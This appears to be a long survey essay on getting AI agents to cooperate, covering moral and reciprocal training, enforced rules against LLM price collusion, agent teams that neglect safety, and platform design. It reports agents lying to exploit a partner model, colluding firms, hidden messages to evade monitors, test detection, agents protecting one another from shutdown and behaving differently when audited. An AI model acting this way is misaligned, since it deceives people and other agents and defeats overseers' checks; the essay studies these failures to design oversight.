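The researchers created the training data by calculating what each type would do under different payoffs and writing out the reasoning. A few hundred examples were enough to move the model's measured preferences towards the intended type. Its choices also became consistent with what it expected its partner to do, which persona prompts had not achieved.

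Some effects extended beyond the games. The moral version's score for resisting jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into breaking its safety rules, rose from 0.22 to 0.84. Its accuracy on questions that test for social bias rose from 0.72 to 0.97, but it made false statements as often as before. *MoralReason* (2025) criticises this work for staying within a few game-theoretic scenarios. The safety tests address part of that criticism, although they aren't social dilemmas. The game tests covered the model's response to each possible move by its partner, so they show whether it would retaliate against a defection, but not whether a partner could learn to exploit it through repeated experimentation.

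### Rewarding moral choices

A developer can also let an agent learn by trial and error and base its reward on a moral theory instead of its own score. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, did this with Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A utilitarian reward equalled the two players' total payoff. A deontological, or duty-based, reward penalised the agent for defecting on a partner that had just cooperated.

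The utilitarian agent learned to cooperate whatever its partner did, as the λ model predicts for an agent that cares only about total welfare. The deontological agent mostly defected after its partner defected. Rewarding total welfare therefore trains an agent to accept exploitation, while a duty not to betray cooperators still lets it protect itself.

Moral rewards also helped agents unlearn a selfish strategy from earlier training, and some of the moral strategies carried over to four other simple games. *MoralReason* objects that those games were too similar to the training game to prove much. The objection is fair, because a model could do well in all of them just by learning which of two labelled actions to pick in a small table of payoffs, and dividing up a real job involves no such labels.

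### Training agents against other learners

Piche and colleagues first tested ordinary reinforcement learning on agents that trained against one another. They used models from several families, including Qwen, Llama and Gemma, and rewarded each agent only for its own points. Every model ended up playing greedily in all three games, though some Qwen models briefly did better first. This is more direct evidence that training for individual reward can remove cooperative habits than the comparisons between reasoning and ordinary models.

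In Trust-and-Split, one of the games, cooperation requires honesty and trust as well as generosity. Two players repeatedly divide ten coins. In each round, each player gets a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The two hands together determine whether a player values each coin at 10 points or 1, so neither knows what the coins are worth to it until it learns the other's hand. The players exchange messages, and then each says how many coins it wants. If the claims add up to more than ten, the players share the coins in proportion to their claims. The best joint strategy is to tell the truth and give all the coins to whoever values them more, trusting that the favour will be returned.

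To teach this, the researchers adapted an algorithm called Advantage Alignment. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the agent would normally expect. In simplified form, training strengthens an action in proportion to

a + βHb,

where a is the action's advantage for the agent, b is its advantage for the partner, H is the sum of the agent's own earlier advantages (with recent rounds counting more), and β sets the strength of the effect.

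Suppose β is 1 and a generous offer has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 2 for its partner. If the agent has recently done well and H is 1, the result is −1 + 2 = 1, and generosity becomes more likely. If it has done badly and H is −1, the result is −1 − 2 = −3, and generosity becomes less likely. The agent therefore learns to help partners after good rounds and to stop after bad ones. When β was zero, every training run ended in greedy play.

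Piche and colleagues compared these reciprocal agents with agents that they had trained to maximise either their own points or the pair's total. The average points per round in Trust-and-Split were:

| Agent's training | Partner's training | Agent | Partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Own points** | Own points | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| **Total points** | Total points | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| **Total points** | Own points | 17.5 | 50.6 |
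| **Reciprocal** | Reciprocal | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| **Reciprocal** | Own points | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| **Reciprocal** | Total points | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Agents trained to maximize their combined payoff did best with one another and worst with selfish partners. Selection would also work against them, since a selfish agent earns more than they do whether its partner is selfish or one of them. Reciprocal agents earn slightly less than selfish ones when they meet a selfish partner, but much more when they meet each other. If partners meet at random, these averages imply that reciprocal agents earn more overall than selfish ones once they make up about a tenth of the population.

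Piche and colleagues also trained a new selfish agent against a fixed reciprocal one, and the selfish agent ended up cooperating. A selfish agent trained against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model running with little reasoning, instead learned to cheat. It sometimes claimed, for instance, that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted this and gave up its coins.

However, two of the eight training runs for reciprocity produced greedy agents. When the researchers applied the same settings to Olmo 3 7B, another open model, all three runs broke down and the model began producing malformed text. They also trained and tested each agent in the same two-player game, so the results don't show that an agent that learned to reciprocate over coins would do so over database queries. A developer can give the algorithm both players' rewards in a simulation, but can't expect competitors to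 share theirs.

### The governance graph

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues put the rules outside the agent, an approach they call Institutional AI. *Institutional AI: A Governance Framework for Distributional AGI Safety* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) argues that training alone can't guarantee what a model has learned to pursue. It cites agents that learned a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agents ran skilfully to the right and ignored it. Similarly, an agent that cooperates throughout training might have learned to pursue something else that happened to coincide with cooperation during training.

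Their alternative is a governance graph, a public map of the standings a firm can have and the events that move it from one to another. In the simulated market, firms could be active, under warning, fined or suspended. A program called the Oracle used fixed formulas, with no language model, to check public data for signs of collusion. Another program, the Controller, could make only the moves the graph allowed, and it recorded each one in a permanent log. Fines began at 35% of a round's profit and rose to 75% and then 100%, with a minimum of $200. Firms could earn credits towards lower fines by competing normally for two rounds.

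The table breaks down Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' results by severity and by model. The last four rows give the average level of collusion on their scale from 0 to 4:

| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Runs with severe collusion** | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| **Runs with strong or severe collusion** | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| **Two Grok-4 Fast firms** | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
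| **Two GPT-5 Mini firms** | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| **Two Gemini 2.5 Flash firms** | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| **Firms running different models** | 3.22 | 3.13 | 1.80 |

The ban seems to have helped with Grok but not with GPT-5 Mini, whose firms colluded more after reading it. Enforcement reduced collusion in every combination of models, so the operator didn't need to know which models were in use.

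The threat of a fine was not enough to prevent collusion. Over 90 runs, the Controller issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and it took action in all but nine runs. It would have imposed few fines if the firms had worked out in advance that collusion was unprofitable. They seem either to have learned this only by being fined, or to have kept colluding mildly and accepted the fines.

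The result also depends on how the researchers measured collusion. They scored it by how much each firm specialised in one product and how much one firm dominated each product, and the Oracle checked for the same two things. Firms that both cut production to raise prices, without dividing the market, could therefore have scored as competitive. The Oracle also checked for simultaneous changes and unusually similar quantities, which might have caught some of this. Total profits fell by 16% compared with the market without rules, but part of that drop came from the fines. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might learn to stay just below fixed thresholds.

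### Costs and signs of failure

Training is mostly a cost per model and monitoring a cost per transaction, so an agent that handles millions of small jobs may be cheaper to train than to monitor. But the developer pays for the training, and much of the benefit of training that makes an agent unconditionally generous goes to the owners of other agents. A company that sells agents has little reason to make them this generous unless customers or platforms demand it. Reciprocal agents are easier to sell because they lose little to selfish partners. A platform operator has a more direct reason to pay for enforcement, since cheating drives away its customers.

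An operator can also demand evidence of good training without seeing the training. Chen and colleagues propose that accredited evaluators test agents in economic games before deployment. A certificate would cover a particular model, prompt, set of tools and type of work, and would expire if any of these changed. To stop developers from preparing agents for well-known games, evaluators would vary the payoffs and wording. An agent that makes the same "fair" choice whatever the payoffs may only have recognised the test. Chen and colleagues want regulators to treat deliberate test detection like the devices some carmakers used to cheat emissions tests.

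Failures of trained cooperation can stay hidden for a long time. An agent from one of Piche and colleagues' two failed runs would look like agents from the successful runs until it had something valuable to divide. Failures of enforcement often leave more evidence, such as a growing number of fines or complaints, but agents that have found a way around the monitor can leave a clean log. Once somebody notices a problem, an operator can change a rule for everyone at once, whereas a faulty disposition may persist until the developer retrains the model and every owner installs the new version.

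### When nobody in a team is responsible

Agents that share a goal can fail together even when none of them is selfish. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams in which a project manager divided the work among eight programmers, all running on the same model. One task was to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

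The teams' software caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agents' software did. The gap was 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1. Teams also did worse in a second task, keeping misinformation out of news recommendations, but there Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models' gaps were between 12 and 17. An operator could not have predicted a model's gap on one task from its gap on the other, or from how well the model behaved alone.

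The researchers attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem for somebody else. Team members tested the complete program less often, and those who saw that it was missing patients were less likely to fix it. In the sepsis task, differences in testing, noticing harm and attempting a fix accounted for 84% of the gap. That figure may be too high because the model that read the transcripts had access to the outcome of each run, although it had to support its judgments with quotations. In the news task, these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

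Most of the obvious remedies were unreliable. Peer review among agents didn't consistently help, even when reviewers had instructions to check for safety problems. A group chat helped some models in the sepsis task but wasn't reliable overall. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety was also ineffective, perhaps because each could still expect the others to act.

Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, helped more. Combining a lead with a document in which the manager set out the safety requirements worked best. This brought teams close to the single agent's level in nearly every case, though with Opus 4.6 the news team remained 8 points behind. The document seems to have made agents more cautious without making them test more, so it added something the lead did not. In a third set of tasks, writing consulting proposals, a team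 of Opus 4.1 agents with an independent ethics lead scored higher on ethics than a single agent. All these results come from Claude models.

The rule gave one agent in each team a duty and the power to carry it out, without using fines or bonuses. It relied on that agent being disposed to keep the software safe, so it suits a company running its own agents. On an open platform, a lead agent that belonged to a competitor could use its permission to edit every file to sabotage the software.

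### Whom the cooperation serves

The prisoner's dilemma leaves out everyone except the players. Suppose A and B sell translations, and "cooperating" means keeping the price high while "defecting" means undercutting the other. The sellers' payoffs are still 5, 3, 1 and 0, but now customers gain or lose as well:

| | Sellers' total | Customers' gain | Everyone's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both charge the high price** | 6 | 0 | 6 |
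| **One undercuts the other** | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| **Both charge the low price** | 2 | 8 | 10 |

An agent that puts a weight λ above 2 on the sellers' total keeps its price high whatever the other seller does. If the total also includes customers, the same agent always charges the low price. A developer who trains agents to cooperate with each other, without counting anyone else's interests, could end up with agents well suited to a cartel.

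Enforcement can do the same harm. The contract that made two knaves cooperate, in which a defector pays its partner 3, would also make it unprofitable for a cartel member to cut prices. Human cartels often collapse because members cheat and courts won't enforce their illegal agreements. A platform that automatically enforced any contract agents signed would remove that obstacle.

Lu and colleagues found this problem in a simulation where two agents repeatedly set prices. One prompt discouraged agents from undermining profits, and another emphasised competition. In the table, the competitive price is the one that two profit-maximising sellers would charge in the one-off game's Nash equilibrium:

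| Agent | Prompt that discouraged price cuts | Prompt that emphasised competition |
|---|---|---|
| **Unmodified GPT-4o** | Close to the monopoly price | Slightly above competitive |
| ***Homo economicus*** | Moderately above competitive | Competitive |
| ***Homo moralis*** | Above competitive, but the lowest of the three | Well below competitive |

The "nice" model was the worst for customers under both prompts, charging them more than even the purely selfish agent did. It had been generous to its partner in the games, and here its partner was a rival seller. Chen and colleagues describe the selfish agents as settling at the monopoly price under the first prompt, but they also find that only the moral agents resisted stable collusion.

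The moral agents' low prices are encouraging but hard to explain from the formula that produced their training data. A *homo moralis* that considers only what would happen if the other seller charged the same price should favour the monopoly price, which gives both sellers the highest profit. The model may have learned a broader idea of fairness from the moral reasoning in its examples. A developer relying on the formula would have predicted the wrong behaviour, so developers would still need to test the agent in a market before selling it.

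Agents that care about one another might also protect each other from people. In Perrault and Wilder's experiment, Claude Fable 5.1 would let itself be shut down to keep another agent running. The experiment didn't test for deception, but an agent with that priority has a reason not to report misconduct that could get another agent shut down. Enforcement has the same problem if agents do the monitoring. The agents in Rehm's fishery almost never voted to expel a named member, and Pierucci and colleagues warn that agents can hide messages to one another in ordinary outputs such as prices.

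The Oracle has the advantage of monitoring agents with fixed formulas, so it is not biased toward the agents it watches, but the formulas still reflect the aims of whoever wrote them. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite research in which platforms and sellers each learned, without any agreement, to exploit biases in AI shopping agents at consumers' expense. An operator that earns a commission on every sale may not want prices to fall. Whether cooperation comes from training or from rules, somebody has to include people outside the group, either in the total that an agent learns to value or in the data that the monitor checks.

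### Institutions or alignment

*Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* makes the broadest case for working on the rules, and the sepsis teams are a clear example of its point that well-aligned agents can still do harm together. The paper concentrates on sanctions because they give rules consequences, but it doesn't call for more punishment. It argues that sanctions must be understandable, legitimate, proportionate and reversible, and proposes that researchers test these features separately. In the market experiment, for instance, they could keep the fines and remove the credits to see how much the chance to regain good standing contributed. In a poster for the paper, the researchers add that as long as people bear the consequences, they should have a say in the values that agents' institutions serve.

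The best reply is that institutions also depend on trustworthy agents. Somebody has to act as the safety lead, judge disputed work and report what the monitor misses. A designer can write rules for these roles too, but then somebody has to check that the agents in them follow the rules, and this chain of checks must end with a person, a simple program or an agent that others have reason to trust. The software manual in the hidden-effort example shows a related limit of rules, since even an honest operator couldn't write a rule about care it had no way to observe.

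This reply is compatible with the position paper, whose title includes "not just", but it counts against the stronger claim in the Institutional AI papers that a designer can treat agents as black boxes and rely on the rules for alignment. That approach worked in a market with two firms and public data, but it would not have worked for the sepsis software, where it mattered whether an agent would run a test that nobody had assigned to it.

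No experiment has yet directly compared training agents to cooperate with enforcing cooperation. In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) proposes a research programme in which matched populations of agents work under different institutions. Researchers could extend this design by varying how the agents were trained. Reciprocal and selfish agents would each work with and without enforcement, on tasks where the monitor can observe only part of what matters, and their scores would include the effects on customers. If enforcement raised the selfish agents' scores much more than the reciprocal agents', an operator could safely spend less on monitoring agents whose reciprocal training was certified. If it raised both equally, certification would not justify relaxing the rules.

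## Rules for populations that mix honest and self-interested agents

An open platform usually has some agents that behave well without supervision and some that don't, and its operator often can't tell them apart. Governments face the same problem with the people who run public services. Le Grand (1997), in *Knights, Knaves or Pawns?*, argues that Britain's post-war welfare state relied on public-spirited "knights" to fund and run it. Its users were supposed to be "pawns", who passively accepted whatever they got. Later reforms treated all these people as self-interested "knaves", and Le Grand points out that neither view rested on evidence.

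Le Grand imagines a hospital where most of the doctors are knights but a few are knaves who neglect their patients to play golf. If the hospital introduces performance-related pay, the knights should carry on as before, because they never worked for the money, and the knaves would have a reason to do their jobs. But the pay could also turn some knights into knaves, an effect called crowding out. That might not matter if the scheme gave knaves exactly the right incentives, but Le Grand doubts that any scheme can. Doctors who care only about their pay will look for ways to raise their scores without helping anyone.

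He prefers policies that work for both types, which he calls robust. Britain's National Health Service, for example, paid up to two thirds of the cost when family doctors improved surgeries that they owned. This gave patients better premises and doctors more valuable property. A platform could do something similar by offering faster service later to agents that hold back queries at busy times. This would give agents that care only about their users a reason to wait, as agents that care about others would do anyway.

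Language-model agents can also behave like Le Grand's pawns. Huang and colleagues' agents, for example, pursued whatever goal the prompt set. With agents like these, the operator mostly needs to know whether their owner is a knight or a knave.

### When harm grows faster than the number of knaves

In *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis*, a chapter of their 1985 book *The Reason of Rules*, the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan defend designing institutions for knaves even if most people are not knaves. They compare this to hiring a builder. A sensible customer checks builders' reputations and picks one who seems trustworthy. The customer's lawyer still drafts the contract as if the builder were a rogue, because the contract is meant to protect the customer if the builder turns out to be one.

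Strict rules also stop people from doing useful things, so the designer has to decide how much misconduct to plan for. Brennan and Buchanan argue that planning for average behaviour leads to rules that are too weak. Suppose half of all monopolists charge the profit-maximising price, while the other half charge the competitive price out of public spirit. If the demand curve is linear, the harm a firm does rises with the square of the gap between its price and the competitive price. A firm that charged the average of the two prices would therefore do a quarter as much harm as a profit-maximiser. But the actual harm per firm is half as much, because half the firms do the full harm and the rest do none. To estimate that harm from a single typical firm, a planner would have to assume its price was 71% of the way from the competitive price to the profit-maximising one. Brennan and Buchanan therefore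 want designers to assume that people are worse than average, though not necessarily as bad as possible.

The same reasoning applies to a platform if harm grows faster than the number of knaves. One agent that floods a database may only slow it down, while several at once could crash it. The following numbers are invented to illustrate the point. Let q be the share of knaves. Each month, the average agent gets

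10 − 400q² under trusting rules, and

7 − 2q under strict rules.

Strict rules reduce every agent's payoff by 3 even if there are no knaves, but they prevent most of the harm that knaves can do. If 5% of agents are knaves, trusting rules yield 9 and strict rules yield 6.9. Trusting rules remain better until the share of knaves reaches about 9%.

Now suppose that all the agents are copies of one model, and that each month there is a 5% chance that they all turn selfish together. The expected share of knaves is still 5%, but the result is very different:

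| | Trusting rules | Strict rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Exactly 5% of agents are selfish** | 9 | 6.9 |
| **Each of 100 agents has its own 5% chance of turning selfish** | 8.8 | 6.9 |
| **All agents have a 5% chance of turning selfish together** | −10 | 6.9 |

In 95 months out of 100, the copies all behave well and trusting rules yield 10. In the other five, q is 1 and the average agent loses 390. The overall average is 9.5 − 19.5 = −10. The harm depends on the average of q², which equals the square of the average share plus the variance of the share. The squared average accounts for a loss of only 1 per agent, and the variance accounts for the other 19.

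Copies of a model have the same weights, so a flaw from training or a cleverly worded message could affect all of them at once. An operator that finds 5% of its agents misbehaving in a typical month therefore knows very little about its risk. Using a variety of models helps, but if the agents were divided equally among n models that failed independently, trusting rules would yield 9 − 19/n and would beat strict rules only with ten or more models. Models with similar training data may not fail independently.

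Agents can also turn selfish together without sharing weights. Brennan and Buchanan describe a dilemma in which defecting gains a player $1 if the other player cooperates and $20 if the other defects. A mildly altruistic player, who values another player's dollar at ten cents, will cooperate only if it expects at least 90% of the players it meets to cooperate. If news of cheating lowered that expectation to 89%, all the altruists would start defecting to protect themselves.

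In this example, a designer who looked only at the worst case would always choose strict rules, because the worst result is 5 with them and −390 without them. Vermeule, in *Precautionary Constitutionalism*, describes similar caution among opponents of the United States Constitution, one of whom wrote that the people should never give rulers a power that could injure them. Vermeule objects that this ignores how likely the injury is. Strict rules are better here only if the monthly chance of a joint failure is above about 0.75%. At 0.1%, trusting rules would yield 9.6 and strict rules 7.

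The objection is sound, but an operator could rarely measure such a small chance. To rule out a monthly risk of 0.75% with 95% confidence, the operator would need about 400 months (33 years) without a joint failure, and developers replace their models much sooner than that. Limiting the damage from a joint failure is usually more practical.

### Screening first and punishing later

The philosopher Philip Pettit starts from the people who comply when designing institutions. According to Tena-Sánchez (2011), in *Exploring Mechanisms of Institutional Design wich Promote Compliance*, Pettit would look for ways to screen people and options before writing any penalties. Courts, for example, let each side reject jurors who have a personal interest in the case, which removes the need to watch those jurors without accusing them of anything. Screening can also add options, such as a way to make complaints.

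Pettit next recommends mild sanctions that don't imply people are wicked. He reserves penalties harsh enough to deter a complete knave for people who keep breaking the rules. He draws on Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, who picture a regulator's options as a pyramid with persuasion at the bottom and loss of a licence at the top. The regulator moves up a level only after milder measures have failed.

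The Boston Fire Department did the opposite, as Bowles recounts in *Machiavelli's Mistake*. The commissioner suspected firefighters of taking long weekends, so he replaced unlimited paid sick leave with a 15-day limit for everyone. When more of them called in sick over Christmas and New Year, he cancelled their holiday bonuses. Sick days rose from 6,432 to 13,431 the following year. Bowles suspects that a heavier penalty would have worked, so the case is also a reason to avoid sanctions that insult people without being severe enough to deter them.

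Escalation also requires deciding who bears the burden of proof. Frey and colleagues contrast tax systems in which the authorities accept a citizen's return unless they can show it is false with systems that deduct tax from gross income and make citizens prove they are owed a refund. They associate the first kind with less evasion, but trusting taxpayers is also easier in a country where they are honest. A platform that accepts agents' reports until it has evidence against them spares honest agents a lot of work, but its operator must be able to get that evidence.

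Pettit disagrees with Brennan and Buchanan less than he seems to, since the customer in the building example also screens first. The main weakness of Pettit's approach is that knaves may face little penalty for their first few offences. Suppose an agent gains 2 each time it cheats, and the operator catches a quarter of the offences but only gives a warning for the first one it catches. On average, the agent will cheat four times and gain 8 by the time it is warned, and it can then switch to a new account. A new identity must therefore cost at least 8 to deter the agent, which is also the minimum penalty that the deterrence condition requires.

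Shared weights make this worse. If 1,000 copies of a model turn selfish on the same day, each has a clean record, so a system that tracks individual accounts will issue 1,000 first warnings. The operator should also count offences by owner and by model.

### Letting self-interested agents check one another

The people who enforce these rules could be knaves too. Farrant and Paganelli argue that Buchanan overlooks this, because his constitution restrains selfish politicians but seems to need public-spirited people to write and enforce it. Hume's solution was to have knaves check one another. The House of Commons might have taken all power for itself, but individual members could gain more from the Crown's rewards for siding with it.

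*BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) describes a backup service that works on a similar principle. Its members store pieces of one another's files. BAR stands for Byzantine, altruistic and rational, the three kinds of computer in the model. Rational computers break the rules whenever they would gain by it, while altruistic ones follow them regardless. Byzantine computers may do anything, because they are faulty, hacked or malicious. The term "Byzantine" comes from a puzzle in which soldiers, some of them traitors, must agree whether to attack or retreat.

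The service guarantees that members can recover their files for as long as their storage agreement lasts. The guarantee holds if at most (n − 2)/3 of the n computers are Byzantine, even if all the others are selfish. A dormitory with 500 computers could tolerate 166 Byzantine ones.

Members sign their messages, which makes some offences easy to prove. If a computer signs a promise to store a file and later signs a reply containing the wrong data, the two messages prove that it broke its promise, and every other member expels it. Silence is harder to punish because nobody can prove who is at fault. Members therefore stop serving a computer that fails to send them an expected message, and they can impose extra work on one that replies late.

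Members also audit one another by comparing records with those of randomly chosen computers. A selfish member would rather skip this work, so the group regularly demands the results of a recent audit. Reporting that nothing is wrong takes as much effort as reporting an offence, so no one gains by overlooking cheats.

The guarantee holds only under certain conditions. A trusted authority must control who joins, and members can't be free to invent new identities. Colluding members count as Byzantine. Rational members must value the service enough to stay, and they must follow the rules when breaking them would gain them nothing, which resembles the partial honesty in Dutta and Sen's theorem. The system is also slower than an earlier one that wasn't built to handle selfish members. Agreeing on a step took less than 60 milliseconds with five computers and about 175 with 23, compared with 15 for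 the earlier system, though part of that difference came from the programming language.

*Rationality-proof consensus* (Martin and Jung, 2018) recommends the same approach for blockchains, where designers often assume that any user who isn't malicious will follow the rules blindly. Designers could also use it for AI agents, but they would need to be careful about the limit on Byzantine members. A group of 30 agents can tolerate nine Byzantine members, so the guarantee would no longer hold if 12 of the agents ran on the same model and a bad update corrupted it. Proving that a translation is careless is also much harder than proving that a stored file is wrong.

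### Equilibria that withstand coalitions and faults

Aiyer and colleagues treat collusion as a fault. Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, instead ask when agents would gain from it. They call a set of strategies k-resilient if no member of any coalition of up to k agents can gain when the coalition departs from it. The set is t-immune if agents that keep to it are no worse off when up to t others depart from it for any reason. It is (k, t)-robust if it has both properties. A Nash equilibrium is only (1, 0)-robust, since it withstands one self-interested agent and no faulty ones.

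*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Halpern, 2008) shows why both properties matter. Suppose a group of agents is bargaining, and each gets 2 if they all stay at the table. If any leave, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0. No coalition of any size can gain by leaving, so staying is k-resilient for every k. But if one agent leaves by mistake, all the others get 0, so staying isn't even 1-immune. A platform that relied on this arrangement could therefore fail because one program crashed, even though no cartel could profit by leaving.

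The t unpredictable agents don't have to be malicious. Abraham and colleagues give the example of altruists in a secret-sharing game, who may want more people to learn the secret than the designer expected. Unusually generous agents can therefore upset a plan that assumes self-interest.

Many games have no equilibrium this robust. One is often possible with a trusted mediator, and the agents can sometimes replace the mediator by exchanging messages among themselves. The number of agents this takes depends on what else they have. The last column gives the smallest group that can withstand a coalition of two and one faulty agent:

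| What the agents have | Condition | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|
| **Private messages only** | n > 3k + 3t | 10 |
| **Private messages, known payoffs and a joint punishment** | n > 2k + 3t | 8 |
| **Cryptography and a trusted registry of keys** | n > k + t | 4 |

The joint punishment leaves everybody worse off than in the equilibrium, including the honest agents that carry it out. The last row also allows a small error, so an agent might still gain slightly by cheating. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2007) proves that smaller groups can't in general meet the conditions in the first two rows. The paper acknowledges that with a registry, the agents have to trust whoever runs it instead of the mediator. The 2006 results also assume that messages travel in fixed rounds, but AI agents reply at very different speeds.

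An operator that everybody trusts can act as the mediator and avoid most of these drawbacks. It still has to choose k and t, and k should be at least the largest number of agents that any one owner controls. On a platform with 1,000 agents and no trusted mediator, the first condition would allow only 33 faulty agents if one owner controlled 300.

### Choosing rules for an agent platform

Each of the rules below relies on an assumption about agents that the operator can check against its own records:

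| Rule | What it assumes | What would show that this is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Strict checks on irreversible actions, discretion elsewhere** | Agents don't combine permitted actions into lasting damage | A permanent loss that no checked action caused |
| **Random audits** | Agents can't tell which jobs the operator will audit | More faults in secretly audited jobs than in ordinary audits |
| **Admission checks** | Agents behave after admission as they did in the test | Agents with high test scores fail audits as often as those that barely passed |
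| **Escalating sanctions** | Most first offences are mistakes, and offenders keep their accounts | Agents reoffend just as often after a warning, or return under new names |
| **Fallback to strict rules** | Cooperation declines slowly enough for the operator to react | Heavy losses while measured cooperation is still high |

Strict checks are most valuable where mistakes are permanent. Suppose it costs $1 to have a person review an action. If a wrongful deletion does $1,000 of damage, a review is worthwhile when the chance of a wrongful deletion is above one in a thousand. If a badly timed query does $2 of damage to other agents, a review is worthwhile only when the chance of bad timing is above one half.

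A few such checks can also protect against joint failures. In the earlier example, suppose that reviewing only irreversible actions lowers each agent's payoff by 0.5 and reduces the harm from 400q² to 40q². With a steady 5% of knaves, the average agent gets 9.4. If all the agents are copies with a 5% chance of turning selfish together, it gets 7.5. In each case, the average agent does better than under either the trusting or the strict rules. Real checks may prevent less than nine tenths of the harm or lower payoffs by more than 0.5, but an operator can go through past incidents to estimate how much harm they would prevent.

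Admission checks help less with this problem. A test that rejects 80% of knaves and wrongly rejects 10% of honest agents would reduce the share of knaves from 5% of applicants to about 1.2% of those admitted. But copies that all pass the test and turn selfish later are as dangerous as before, so the operator should also limit how many agents run on any one model. Roles with special permissions, such as administrator, need stricter checks because owners who planned to misuse them would be among the keenest to get them. Brennan and Buchanan make a similar point about political office, which they compare to a monopoly licence sold at auction, where the highest bidder is likely to be the firm that would exploit it most.

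Random audits deter cheating and let the operator estimate how common it is. If 5% of jobs are bad, 50 audits have a 92% chance of finding at least one, but estimating the rate reliably takes more audits. Suppose an operator audits 50 jobs a month and switches to strict rules whenever at least 10% fail. If the true rate stayed at 5%, it would switch by mistake about one month in ten. With 200 audits a month, this would happen in fewer than one month in a hundred. These figures assume that agents behave the same way whether or not they expect an audit, which a model trained to please its graders may not do.

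The fallback to strict rules has to be fast. Suppose the operator uses the original trusting rules with copies of one model, and any joint failure begins at the start of a month. To do better on average than with permanently strict rules, the operator must notice the failure and switch within about four days. If the agents can do all their damage in an hour, only checks already in place will help.

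Chassang's pragmatic enforcers used a fallback of this kind when they stopped sharing because too few others shared. On a platform, a rival could exploit the fallback by planting enough bad agents to trigger strict rules for everybody. The operator can make this harder by restricting only the owners or models whose audits got worse, unless the problem is widespread. The operator also needs a way to lift the strict rules later. Agents may behave well only because of those rules, so the operator should relax them for a random sample of agents first and compare that group's audits with the rest.
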